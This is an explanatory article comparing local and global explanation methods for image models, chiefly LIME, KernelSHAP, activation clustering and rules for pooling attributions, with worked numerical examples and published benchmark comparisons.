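# Do global-aware explanation methods recover more important concepts than local ones? KernelSHAP, LIME and clustering-based methods on vision models

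## Local explanations, global explanations and concepts in images

Explanation methods for image models estimate what a neural network's output depends on. The network passes an image's pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, using weights learned in training, and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability that the image shows a zebra. There can be millions of weights, and nobody can tell why the network gave an output just by reading them. Researchers therefore alter the image and observe how the output changes, or record what the inner layers compute. A *local explanation* describes what mattered for the output on one image, while a *global explanation* describes what matters for the model's outputs across a class of images or a whole dataset. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a medical example, where one can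 ask why a model gave a particular patient a diagnosis or why it gives that diagnosis to a set of patients in general.

Global methods draw on more information than local ones, which could make them better at finding what a model relies on. This is hard to settle, partly because researchers use "global" to mean several different things.

### One network, two questions

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. FaceNet, a network for this task, turns each photograph into an *embedding*, a vector that represents the whole image (for a face, 512 numbers). Software then compares the embeddings $f_A$ and $f_B$ by their cosine similarity:

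$$S = \frac{f_A \cdot f_B}{\|f_A\|\,\|f_B\|}$$

A score near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Whoever runs the system picks the threshold above which a pair counts as a match.

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, measure how much a face part contributes to the similarity score of a particular pair of photographs by blanking out that part in both and computing the score again. If blanking out the eyes lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.80, the eyes contributed 0.14; if the score rises, the eyes had been lowering it. In one of their examples, the two photographs are nearly identical except that the subject's eyes are closed in one, and the method marks the eyes as dissimilar and the rest of the face as similar. In another, two different people get a score of 0.47, and the upper half of the face accounts for the resemblance.

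A local explanation of a face verification network applies to one pair of photographs. Someone deciding whether to use the network at a border crossing would rather know which parts of a face affect its decisions in general, and these can differ from the parts that matter for a single pair. An earlier study, *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), scored face parts on single photographs with KernelSHAP, a popular local method. It found that the important parts changed from one photograph to the next, more so for one of the two networks it tested than for the other.

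### Regions, activations and two senses of "concept"

A *region* is a connected part of an image that a method keeps or removes as a unit. It can be a square patch, a face part such as the nose, or a superpixel, which is a patch of neighbouring pixels that look alike. *Removal* (also "occlusion" or "deletion") means replacing a region with a filler, such as painting the nose grey, to see how the output changes. An *attribution* is a number that represents how much a region or concept contributed to an output, like the 0.14 for the eyes above. A *heatmap*, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its attribution.

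Other methods use the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at an inner layer for a given image. In a convolutional network, the type used in most of the work discussed here, activations form a stack of small maps called *channels*. One channel might have high values wherever the image contains fur.

A *concept* is something a person could name, such as an eye or a stripe, that a model may rely on. The word sometimes means a type of region, such as eyes across all photographs of faces, and sometimes a pattern in the model's activations. Schrouff and colleagues describe a standard way to find such a pattern for stripes, which is to train a linear classifier to tell the activations for pictures of stripes from those for random pictures, then take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

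Some concepts exist in only one of these senses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the local method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. A direction in the model's activations might capture it. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) shows activation patterns, including one labelled "yawning animal", whose strength is scattered over distant parts of each picture. A method that scores connected regions may therefore disagree with one that scores activation patterns because they rank different things.

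### Important to the model, meaningful to a person

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. A heatmap that highlights the mouth is unfaithful if the mouth does not affect the score, even if the heatmap looks plausible.

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) call a concept meaningful if different people attach similar meanings to it, and important if its presence is necessary for the model to predict the class correctly. Their method, ACE, ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for the class "basketball" in one widely used classifier, ahead of the ball. They then looked at 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A person listing concepts for basketball would probably have started with the ball and might have left out the jerseys.

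Human-drawn face parts carry the same risk. Doh and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that dividing a face into eyes, nose and mouth may not match how a network treats it. They use the network's responses to filter the list of parts, which removes those that do not matter to the network but cannot add a pattern missing from the list.

A network can encode a concept without relying on it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in images where the bars were also red or green at random. It reached 100% accuracy on test images. Colour was useless for the task, yet the activations still separated red from green. A method that lists every concept it can find in the activations will therefore include concepts that the network doesn't use.

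### Why people wanted more than heatmaps

A few local explanations can reveal a general rule if the rule is simple. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Twelve students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and ten trusted the classifier. After seeing which superpixels drove the same predictions, 25 students mentioned snow and three still trusted the classifier.

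Ten pictures were enough there because snow decided nearly every case. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) cite a harder example. About 20% of the "horse" training pictures in a well-known image collection carried a watermark, and models learned to use it. To notice a pattern like that, someone has to look through many heatmaps and remember what they showed. Ribeiro and colleagues had already used the term "budget" for the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. Some methods use up that budget on one picture. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) calculate that drawing one heatmap per neuron yields about 8,000 heatmaps for a single image in a mid-sized network, and they compress these to ten.

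Heatmaps are also criticised for showing where the output is sensitive but not what matters at that location. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) makes the same distinction. A bright patch on a bird's wing could stand for its colour, its shape or the texture of the feathers. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heatmaps were enough for real users to spot biases in simple cases, which fits the husky result, but were of little use in complex ones. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw identical heatmaps confidently found support for opposite conclusions.

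This evidence shows that people have trouble using local output, not that global methods identify the important concepts more accurately. Hinns and Martens also stress that methods describing a whole dataset at once tend to miss behaviour that occurs only occasionally. The watermark, for example, could easily be missing from a list of what matters for horses on average.

### Four places where a dataset can enter

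An explanation method can use images other than the one being explained in any combination of four steps. Calling the method local or global does not specify which steps use them.

The dataset may determine *the concepts themselves*. Doh and colleagues defined their concepts by hand, using facial landmarks to divide the face into 13 or 30 parts. ACE instead cuts about 50 images of a class into pieces and clusters those that produce similar activations. MAGE, from *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023), records where each channel responds most strongly in each of many images, and groups the channels that respond in the same places.

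Global information may enter *the quantity that the method scores*, which is usually the change in the model's output when a concept is removed from the image being explained. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues object that this score does not reflect whether the concept matters across images, because removal happens in one image at a time. They instead measure how removal changes the image's relation to the others. In the version that Doh and colleagues adapted for faces, the score is the number of places the altered image moves in a ranking of the whole set.

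Another approach, *pooling*, combines the scores that a local method produces for many images. Doh and colleagues pooled 200 rankings of face parts by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each item points for its place in each ranking. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) collects per-image explanations into a histogram. Pooling needs units that mean the same thing in every image, and pixels don't meet this requirement. Schrouff and colleagues note that one cannot simply average pixel scores to learn which pixels matter for a class. Superpixels have the same problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues left for future work. Face parts, such as the left eye, avoid it because they keep their meaning from one photograph to the next.

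The least visible way for information from other images to enter a local explanation is through the reference for "absent", meaning whatever replaces the hidden parts of the image. A replacement is needed because an ordinary image network cannot accept an image with missing pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced KernelSHAP, defines the value of a partly hidden input as $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the average output $f(z)$ over inputs $z$ that agree with the visible parts $S$. Because this average runs over data, the explanation of one photograph can depend on many others, though in practice a fixed filler often replaces the average.

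| Method | Concepts | Scored quantity | Pooling | Reference for "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | No: regions of one image | No: output on that image | No | Yes by definition; no with a fixed filler |
| LIME | No: regions of one image | No: output on that image | No | No: grey or similar filler |
| Averaged local scores | No, but they must match across images | No | Yes | As in the local method |
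| Activation clustering (MAGE) | Yes: channels grouped over many images | Yes: the image's relation to other images | Optional | No: removal within one image |

*Does a dataset enter the method at this step?*

Doh and colleagues (2025) call LIME and MAGE "global-aware", in contrast to KernelSHAP, which they call local. The table supports this label for MAGE but not for LIME. The L in LIME stands for "local", and two years earlier Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, a group that shares three authors with the 2025 paper, described its explanations as generally local. Doh and colleagues concede this but argue that LIME gains a kind of spatial awareness because it fits a simple surrogate model to a neighbourhood of the embedding space. This is weak support for the contrast, because the neighbourhood consists of altered copies of one photograph, and KernelSHAP fits a surrogate to altered copies in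 much the same way, with different weights. If either method can be said to use a dataset, it is KernelSHAP, through its reference.

Other authors draw the line between local and global differently. Ghorbani and colleagues call ACE global, although it explains one class at a time. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classifies explanations of a class as "semi-local" and reserves "global" for explanations of the whole model. For methods that offer both local and global views, Hinns and Martens use the term "semi-global", and Kondapaneni and colleagues use "glocal". It seems more useful to say which of the four steps uses a dataset than to argue over the label.

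### Two versions of the question

Ribeiro and colleagues observed that features which matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. This is easy to see in models with an explicit list of concepts, such as the classifiers described in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose last layer multiplies each concept's value by a weight. The weight on "stripes" for the class "zebra" is that concept's global importance and is the same for every picture. But in a picture where the value for "stripes" is zero, the concept adds nothing to the result.

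"Which method finds the important concepts better?" can mean either which method produces the best shared ranking of concepts for the whole dataset, or which produces the best ranking for each image. Suppose that removing the eyes has the largest effect in 70 faces out of 100, and removing the mouth has the largest effect in the other 30. A shared ranking should put the eyes first, but the top part will then be wrong for 30 faces.

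Write $V_i(\pi)$ for how well an ordering $\pi$ of the concepts fits image $i$, on whatever measure of faithfulness one adopts. For $n$ images,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\pi} V_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi)$$

The left side, where each image gets its own best ordering, cannot be smaller, because the shared ordering is also an option for every image. With perfect knowledge, individual rankings therefore do at least as well as a shared one, and the gap grows with the differences between images. But real methods estimate each ranking from a limited number of altered pictures, and Hinns and Martens describe noise and instability as common in heatmap methods. A ranking pooled over 200 faces may be closer to the true ordering for one face than the noisy ranking computed from that face alone. A global method could therefore do better even on the per-image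 version, if the images are similar enough and the local estimates bad enough.

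## How LIME and KernelSHAP score the regions of one image

LIME and KernelSHAP both explain one output of a network by hiding parts of the picture in many combinations and fitting a simple formula to the results. They share these steps:

1. Split the image into $M$ regions.
2. Draw many *masks*. A mask $z$ is a list of $M$ ones and zeros, with $z_i = 1$ for a visible region and $z_i = 0$ for a hidden one.
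3. For each mask, make an altered picture with a filler over the hidden regions.
4. Run the network on every altered picture and record the output $f(z)$.
5. Fit a linear surrogate, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_M z_M$, to the recorded outputs.
6. Report the coefficient $\phi_i$ as the attribution of region $i$.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

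where $\pi(z)$ is the weight of a mask and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated surrogates. The function $\pi$ is usually called the *kernel*.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that LIME's coefficients are meaningful only if the surrogate stays close to the network's outputs. A linear surrogate gives each region the same effect regardless of which other regions are visible. Networks rarely behave this way, so the surrogate's predictions will be wrong for some masks, and the kernel's weighting determines which ones.

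### Weights, penalties and masks

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the surrogate to be accurate near the original picture. Their kernel is

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the altered picture and the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Their penalty allows at most $K$ regions to have a coefficient. The algorithm picks these with the lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, then refits them by ordinary least squares. All other regions get zero. In their example with a photograph, $K$ was 10.

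The LIME software for images works a little differently. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default settings. The software tosses a coin for each region, draws 1,000 masks, and fills each hidden region with that region's own mean colour. It measures distance between masks instead of pictures, so the weight depends only on the share $t$ of regions that are hidden:

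$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

A picture with half its regions hidden gets a weight of about 0.50, and one with 90% hidden gets about 0.02. A ridge penalty replaces the limit on $K$ and shrinks all coefficients slightly. Garreau and Mardaoui treat this penalty as negligible when there are 1,000 masks and about 100 regions.

KernelSHAP has no penalty. For a mask with $s$ visible regions, Lundberg and Lee set

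$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

This weight is highest for nearly complete and nearly empty pictures. With 13 regions, a mask that shows one region counts 462 times as much as a mask that shows six. For the complete picture and the empty one, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the network exactly on both.

| | LIME, original description | LIME, default image software | KernelSHAP |
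|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | A random number of visible regions, chosen at random | A coin toss for each region | All masks if $M$ is small, otherwise a sample |
| Weight | Falls with distance from the original picture | Falls with the share of hidden regions | Highest near both extremes |
| Penalty | At most $K$ regions get a coefficient | Ridge | None |
| Filler | Grey | Mean colour of the region | Average over data, or a fixed filler |

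The filler that replaces hidden regions is the only part of either method that can draw on other images. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's way of filling gaps is equivalent to one of the approximations they use for KernelSHAP. With the same regions and filler, the two methods have the same access to the dataset and differ in kernel, penalty and sampling, so "global awareness" cannot explain why LIME beats KernelSHAP on a test.

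### Why KernelSHAP's weights give Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For an image, start with every region hidden and reveal the regions one at a time in a random order. Each region changes the output by some amount when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

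Here $S$ runs over the sets of regions that could already be visible when region $i$ appears, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution ought to have. The attributions plus the constant $\phi_0$ should add up to the model's output on the full picture (*local accuracy*). A feature that is absent from the original input should get zero (*missingness*). If the model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution should not fall (*consistency*). Among surrogates of the linear form above, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee prove that weighted least squares with their kernel and no penalty returns exactly these values. The intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, least squares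 computes averages, and the kernel weights them in the right proportions.

LIME's kernel and penalty are chosen heuristically and generally produce values that differ from Shapley values. A precursor paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), described LIME's examples as approximate Shapley values with a different kernel.

The theorem is a strong argument for Shapley values if one wants those three properties, but it doesn't show that the region with the highest Shapley value is the most important one in every useful sense. Lundberg and Lee also compared Shapley values with people's judgments. In one test, 52 participants read about three men who jointly earned \$1 for each question their highest scorer answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned \$5, which Shapley values split into \$3, \$2 and \$0. Across this and a similar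 test about a sickness score, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or a third method. The participants knew the rule that produced the payoff or score, so the tests measured how people divide credit, and they involved no images or neural networks.

### An example with four regions

Suppose a network scores a picture for "zebra". Regions A, B and C each contain enough stripes for the network to detect them, and region D shows savanna grass. The score starts at 0, increases by 0.60 if at least one of A, B and C is visible, and increases by 0.17 if D is visible. The full picture therefore scores 0.77, and the picture with every region hidden scores 0.

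A, B and C each have a Shapley value of 0.20. In any order, whichever of them appears first raises the output by 0.60 and the other two add nothing, and each comes first in a third of the orders. D always adds 0.17, so that is its Shapley value. The regression gives the same values. The infinite weights fix $\phi_0 = 0$ and the sum of the coefficients at 0.77, so if A, B and C each have coefficient $a$, D must have $0.77 - 3a$. Minimising the weighted squared error over the other 14 masks gives $9a = 1.8$, hence $a = 0.20$.

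If LIME gives all 16 masks the same weight and uses no penalty, each coefficient is the average output with the region visible minus the average with it hidden. The stripes contribute 0.60 whenever A is visible. When A is hidden, they still contribute 0.60 unless B and C are hidden too, which is the case in a quarter of those masks, so their average contribution is 0.45. A's coefficient is therefore 0.15, as are B's and C's, and D's is 0.17. The constant term is 0.30, so the surrogate predicts $0.30 + 0.45 + 0.17 = 0.92$ for the full picture, which violates local accuracy because the network gives 0.77.

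Hiding one region at a time gives the four regions scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.17. Hiding A changes nothing because B and C still show stripes.

| Kernel | A, B, C (each) | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden at a time | 0 | 0.17 | Grass |
| LIME's default width, no penalty | 0.04 | 0.17 | Grass |
| Equal weights | 0.15 | 0.17 | Grass |
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.17 | Stripes |

Every row uses the same network, picture, regions and filler, and none uses a dataset, so the top concept changes only because of the kernel.

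All the rows are correct. The first shows what happens if a single patch disappears, and the last divides up the 0.77. But the first three are misleading for finding important concepts, because they rank grass first even though stripes account for 0.60 of the output and grass for 0.17. KernelSHAP ranks the striped patches above grass only narrowly. With a fourth striped patch, the Shapley value of each would drop to 0.15, and grass would come first there too.

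Choosing better regions does help. If A, B and C form a single region, the output is 0.60 for that region plus 0.17 for D. A linear surrogate fits this exactly, so all four kernels return 0.60 and 0.17.

### What theory says about the kernel

The rows of the table also show what the width of LIME's kernel does. As the width shrinks, only masks with at most one hidden region keep any influence, and the coefficients approach the first row. As it grows, they approach the equal-weights row. Garreau and Mardaoui derive a formula for that second limit, where the coefficient of region $j$ becomes

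$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\bigr)$$

For region A, this is $2\,(0.685 - 0.61) = 0.15$.

The default width matters less in a real photograph than it does with four regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs average about 60 superpixels each. Coin tosses over 60 regions nearly always hide about half of them, so most masks have similar weights. With 56 irrelevant regions added to the zebra example, the default kernel gives A, B and C about 0.14 each, close to the equal-weights result. The Shapley values stay at 0.20, so LIME and KernelSHAP would still disagree about which region comes first.

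The methods disagree about redundant patches, and also about the opposite case, a pattern that the network recognises only when it is complete. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that returns 1 if all pixels of a fixed shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ under a wide kernel. For four superpixels that is 0.125 each, while the Shapley values would be 0.25 each and hiding one region at a time would give 1 each. Even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel halves the first one's coefficient. An object that the segmentation cuts into many pieces can therefore drop in LIME's ranking even though the network depends on it completely.

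Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's explanations are additive. If a model is the sum of two models, its explanation is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty. This supports LIME as a sound method for simple models. They checked deep networks only indirectly, by comparing LIME with integrated gradients, which averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from the filler image to the original. They took the top five superpixels from each method for 1,000 pictures and measured overlap as the number of shared superpixels divided by the number on either list. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. They did not test which of the two methods is better.

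### How many masks are enough

Doh and colleagues divide the face into either 13 or 30 regions. With 13 regions there are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ masks. A network that processes 1,000 images a second gets through them in about eight seconds, so KernelSHAP can use every mask and return exact Shapley values, without sampling error. With 30 regions there are about 1.07 billion masks, which would take the same network about twelve days, so errors in KernelSHAP's ranking may come from using only a sample of them.

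KernelSHAP's kernel makes sampling more feasible than these numbers suggest. With 30 regions, only 930 masks show or hide just one or two regions, and together they carry about 40% of the total finite weight. The other 60% is spread over the remaining billion or so masks.

Noise matters more when the scores are close. In the zebra example, suppose LIME draws masks at random with equal weights. The standard error of a coefficient is then roughly $0.3/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ masks, or 0.03 for 100 masks and 0.01 for 1,000. D leads each of the others by only 0.02, so with 100 masks LIME would quite often rank a striped patch first by chance, and a second run on the same picture could reverse the order.

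Garreau and Mardaoui give a number of masks that guarantees stable coefficients. It grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, a factor of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default kernel width. Far fewer are enough in practice, and 1,000 masks came close to the predicted values in their own experiments. The formula is more useful as a guide to when more masks are needed, which is when regions are smaller and more numerous or the kernel is narrower.

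*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned documents and measured how consistently the runs ranked the regions, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Segmentation affected consistency more than any other factor. Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, was the least stable, with an average correlation of 0.432. Segmentations with fewer, more structured regions reached high consistency with fewer masks.

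Lundberg and Lee compared the noise of KernelSHAP and LIME by repeating each estimate 200 times on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling of Shapley values to give stable estimates, and LIME's estimates could differ significantly from the Shapley values. For efficiency, they ran KernelSHAP with a form of the lasso, which reintroduced a penalty. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, they used 50,000 masks per image, fifty times LIME's default.

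Estimates on photographs seem to be noisier. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) looked for the smallest set of top-scoring features that would preserve a network's prediction at a chosen confidence level. KernelSHAP showed high uncertainty and needed substantially larger areas than FastSHAP, which trains a second network to output estimated Shapley values. Sampling noise is a plausible cause, though this comparison doesn't isolate it. FastSHAP still explains one picture at a time, but it trains on many, so a dataset can improve local scores by making them less noisy.

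### What goes in the gaps

Every attribution is relative to a filler. Garreau and Mardaoui show this most clearly for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. LIME's coefficient for region $j$ is then

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{region } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \text{filler}_u)$$

A region that already looks like its filler scores zero, regardless of how the model uses it. In one example with a handwritten digit, the model's largest weights were in the lower right corner, but that region scored zero because both the picture and the filler were black there. LIME's default filler, the region's mean colour, causes the same problem in plain areas. Replacing a uniformly blue region of sky with its mean colour leaves the picture unchanged, so the region scores zero even if the network relies heavily on blue sky.

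The average over data in KernelSHAP's definition is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee simplify it in two steps. First, they fill the hidden regions with content from other data, whether or not it matches the visible regions. Then they replace all of that content with its average, which is exact only if the model is linear. Alkhatib and Lowry note that the first step can create unrealistic combinations. They use a fixed filler because it is simple and works with many methods.

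A generative model can fill removed regions with more realistic content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a variant called LIME-G replaces LIME's grey with generated content and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Because a generative model learns from many pictures, this brings a dataset into LIME in the same way as in KernelSHAP. However, if the model fills a gap in a field of grass, it will probably fill it with more grass, and the grass will then seem not to matter.

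### Superpixels or segments

Superpixel algorithms don't take objects into account. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes how this causes problems when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another, and lets the user outline the relevant area by hand. More recent methods segment the image with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to divide images into objects and their parts. SAM was trained on many other images, so these methods use information from outside the image being explained, but researchers still classify them as local.

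*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates Shapley values for SAM's segments and compares this method with KernelSHAP, LIME and others, run on superpixels. Its two measures, *insertion* and *deletion*, reveal or hide regions in order of claimed importance and average the network's output over the steps. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are better. *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (Hasić, 2025) uses the same measures on the same type of network, so the two papers together allow a more informative comparison than either alone.

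| Scoring method | Regions | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP (Sun and colleagues) | SLIC superpixels | 64.5 | 26.6 |
| LIME (Sun and colleagues) | SLIC superpixels | 76.6 | 25.3 |
| Sampled Shapley values (Hasić) | SLIC superpixels | 80.7 | 23.8 |
| Sampled Shapley values (Hasić) | Quickshift superpixels | 82.3 | 24.2 |
| Explain Any Concept (Sun and colleagues) | SAM segments | 83.4 | 23.8 |
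| One segment at a time (Hasić) | SAM and SAM 2 segments | 91.1 | 9.0 |

*Scores for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs.*

The table casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' claim that much of their lead comes from SAM. With regions from SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, the insertion score ranges from 64.5 to 80.7 depending on how one computes the attributions. Moving from the 80.7 result to SAM segments adds less than three points on insertion and nothing on deletion. The two works may have used different pictures and different numbers of superpixels, so small gaps between their scores mean little. But a 16-point difference between two estimates of the same Shapley values suggests that KernelSHAP did badly in the first row because of poor estimation, perhaps from too few masks.

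Sun and colleagues changed the regions and also the surrogate, which is a small network that reuses the last layer of the network under study. When they replaced it with a linear surrogate and kept SAM's segments, the insertion score fell from 81.8 to 78.1 on ImageNet and from 87.1 to 74.9 on COCO, another collection of photographs. The drop on COCO is about 12 points, while the full method led LIME by only about 4 in the main comparison. The surrogate clearly contributes to that lead, but its share cannot be calculated by subtraction because the figures come from separate runs whose scores for the full method do not match.

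Hasić uses no surrogate. For each segment, his method adds the rise in output when the segment appears alone on an empty background to the fall in output when only that segment is removed from the full picture. In the zebra example, this gives 0.60 for each striped patch and 0.34 for the grass, so the stripes rank first. Over 10,000 photographs and four networks, the method beat Explain Any Concept on both measures, except for deletion on one small network, and took 1.6 seconds per picture instead of 60. Part of its advantage on these measures may come from the fact that the method and the test both insert and delete segments.

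Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *DSEG-LIME*, come closest to isolating the effect of the regions. They ran four variants of LIME on 50 photographs, with 256 masks for each, using either SAM segments or one of four superpixel algorithms, tuned to produce similar numbers of regions (about 16 per photograph). In one test, they kept only the regions that LIME had picked out, changed the background, and counted how many photographs the network still classified the same way. With plain LIME, the count was 28 for SAM segments and 13 to 18 for superpixels. A similar test without the changed background showed no such advantage, with 36 photographs for SAM and 33 to 38 for superpixels.

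When regions were hidden in order of importance, SAM scored 1.25 with plain LIME, worse than SLIC at 0.68 (lower is better). With the other three variants, SAM scored about 0.4 and SLIC about 0.7. Segment quality can't easily explain such a large difference, because the variants use the same segments. With 50 pictures, a few odd cases could be responsible.

People preferred SAM's segments in two studies. Knab and colleagues asked 87 online participants to rate explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5. SAM averaged 4.16, and the best superpixel algorithm 3.25. In Sun and colleagues' study, six graduate students judged 200 pictures, with three students per picture, and a majority favoured the SAM-based Explain Any Concept on 137. An outline of a whole guitar is easier to understand than a few ragged patches of it, but the network may not treat the guitar as a unit. Knab and colleagues acknowledge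 that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works.

No superpixel algorithm is reliably the best alternative either. Quickshift was the least consistent on documents, and Knab and colleagues' participants rated it lowest. But in Hasić's tests, it beat SLIC on insertion for all four networks, by 1.6 to 6.2 points, with the same sampled Shapley values. A comparison that lets LIME and KernelSHAP each use their default regions could therefore favor either method because of the regions rather than the kernel.

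## From many image explanations to one ranking of concepts

Running LIME or KernelSHAP on 200 photographs produces 200 lists of region scores. To turn these into a general claim about the model, one has to decide which regions in different photographs count as the same concept and how to combine their scores. Either decision can change which concept ranks first, even if every local score is exact.

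### Matching regions across images

The simplest option is to match by position and average the heatmaps pixel by pixel. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show why this fails for ordinary photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. In the averaged heatmap, the centre of the image scored highest, presumably because ships usually appear there. Matching by position works better for images that line up, such as the small pictures of handwritten digits whose pixel scores Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019) pooled in *NormLime*.

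Doh and colleagues divided faces into parts using facial landmarks, which give a more flexible match. The software they used, Google's MediaPipe, does not outline hair or ears, so neither can appear in the ranking as a separate concept.

For other subjects, a segmentation model can find parts by name. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts typical of each class, edited the lists, and used the model DINO-X to look for those parts in each photograph. This takes little work, but it can only find parts on the list.

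A network can also transfer labels from a few hand-labelled images to the rest. In *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), people marked the parts in 15% of the bird and car photographs. For each remaining photograph, the software found the labelled one with the most similar activations, cut the new photograph into 60 superpixels, and matched them to the labelled parts. It matched them by similarity in activations and checked that the matched points kept a consistent spatial arrangement. The paper recommends taking these activations from the network being explained. The labels then depend on how that network represents the images, so two parts that it fails to distinguish could get the same name.

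### Ten images, three concepts

Suppose the regions match, the local scores are exact, and a model processes ten photographs of faces. Two of the people wear glasses, and removing the glasses changes the output by 0.90. In all ten photographs, removing the mouth changes the output by 0.10 and removing the nose changes it by 0.05.

The *mean absolute score* of concept $j$ over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{ij}|$$

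where $a_{ij}$ is the concept's attribution in image $i$, or zero if the concept is missing. The bars matter because an effect of +0.5 in one image and −0.5 in another would otherwise average to nothing. Glasses get $(2 \times 0.90)/10 = 0.18$, ahead of the mouth at 0.10 and the nose at 0.05.

*Borda count* uses only the order within each image. With three concepts, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. The mouth comes second in the two photographs with glasses and first in the other eight, for a total of 18 points. The nose gets 8 points. Glasses get 4, all from the two photographs that contain them, and come last.

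| Pooling rule | Glasses | Mouth | Nose | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Glasses |
| LIME's submodular pick | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Glasses |
| NormLIME | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.01 | Glasses |
| Average rank where the concept is present (lower is better) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Glasses |
| Average rank over all images (lower is better) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Mouth |
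| Borda count | 4 | 18 | 8 | Mouth |

*An invented example. The figures come from applying each rule to the ten images.*

Glasses rank first by the mean if they appear in more than one image in nine, but by Borda count only if they appear in more than two thirds. Borda count also doesn't account for the size of an effect, so glasses would still get 4 points if removing them changed the output by only 0.11.

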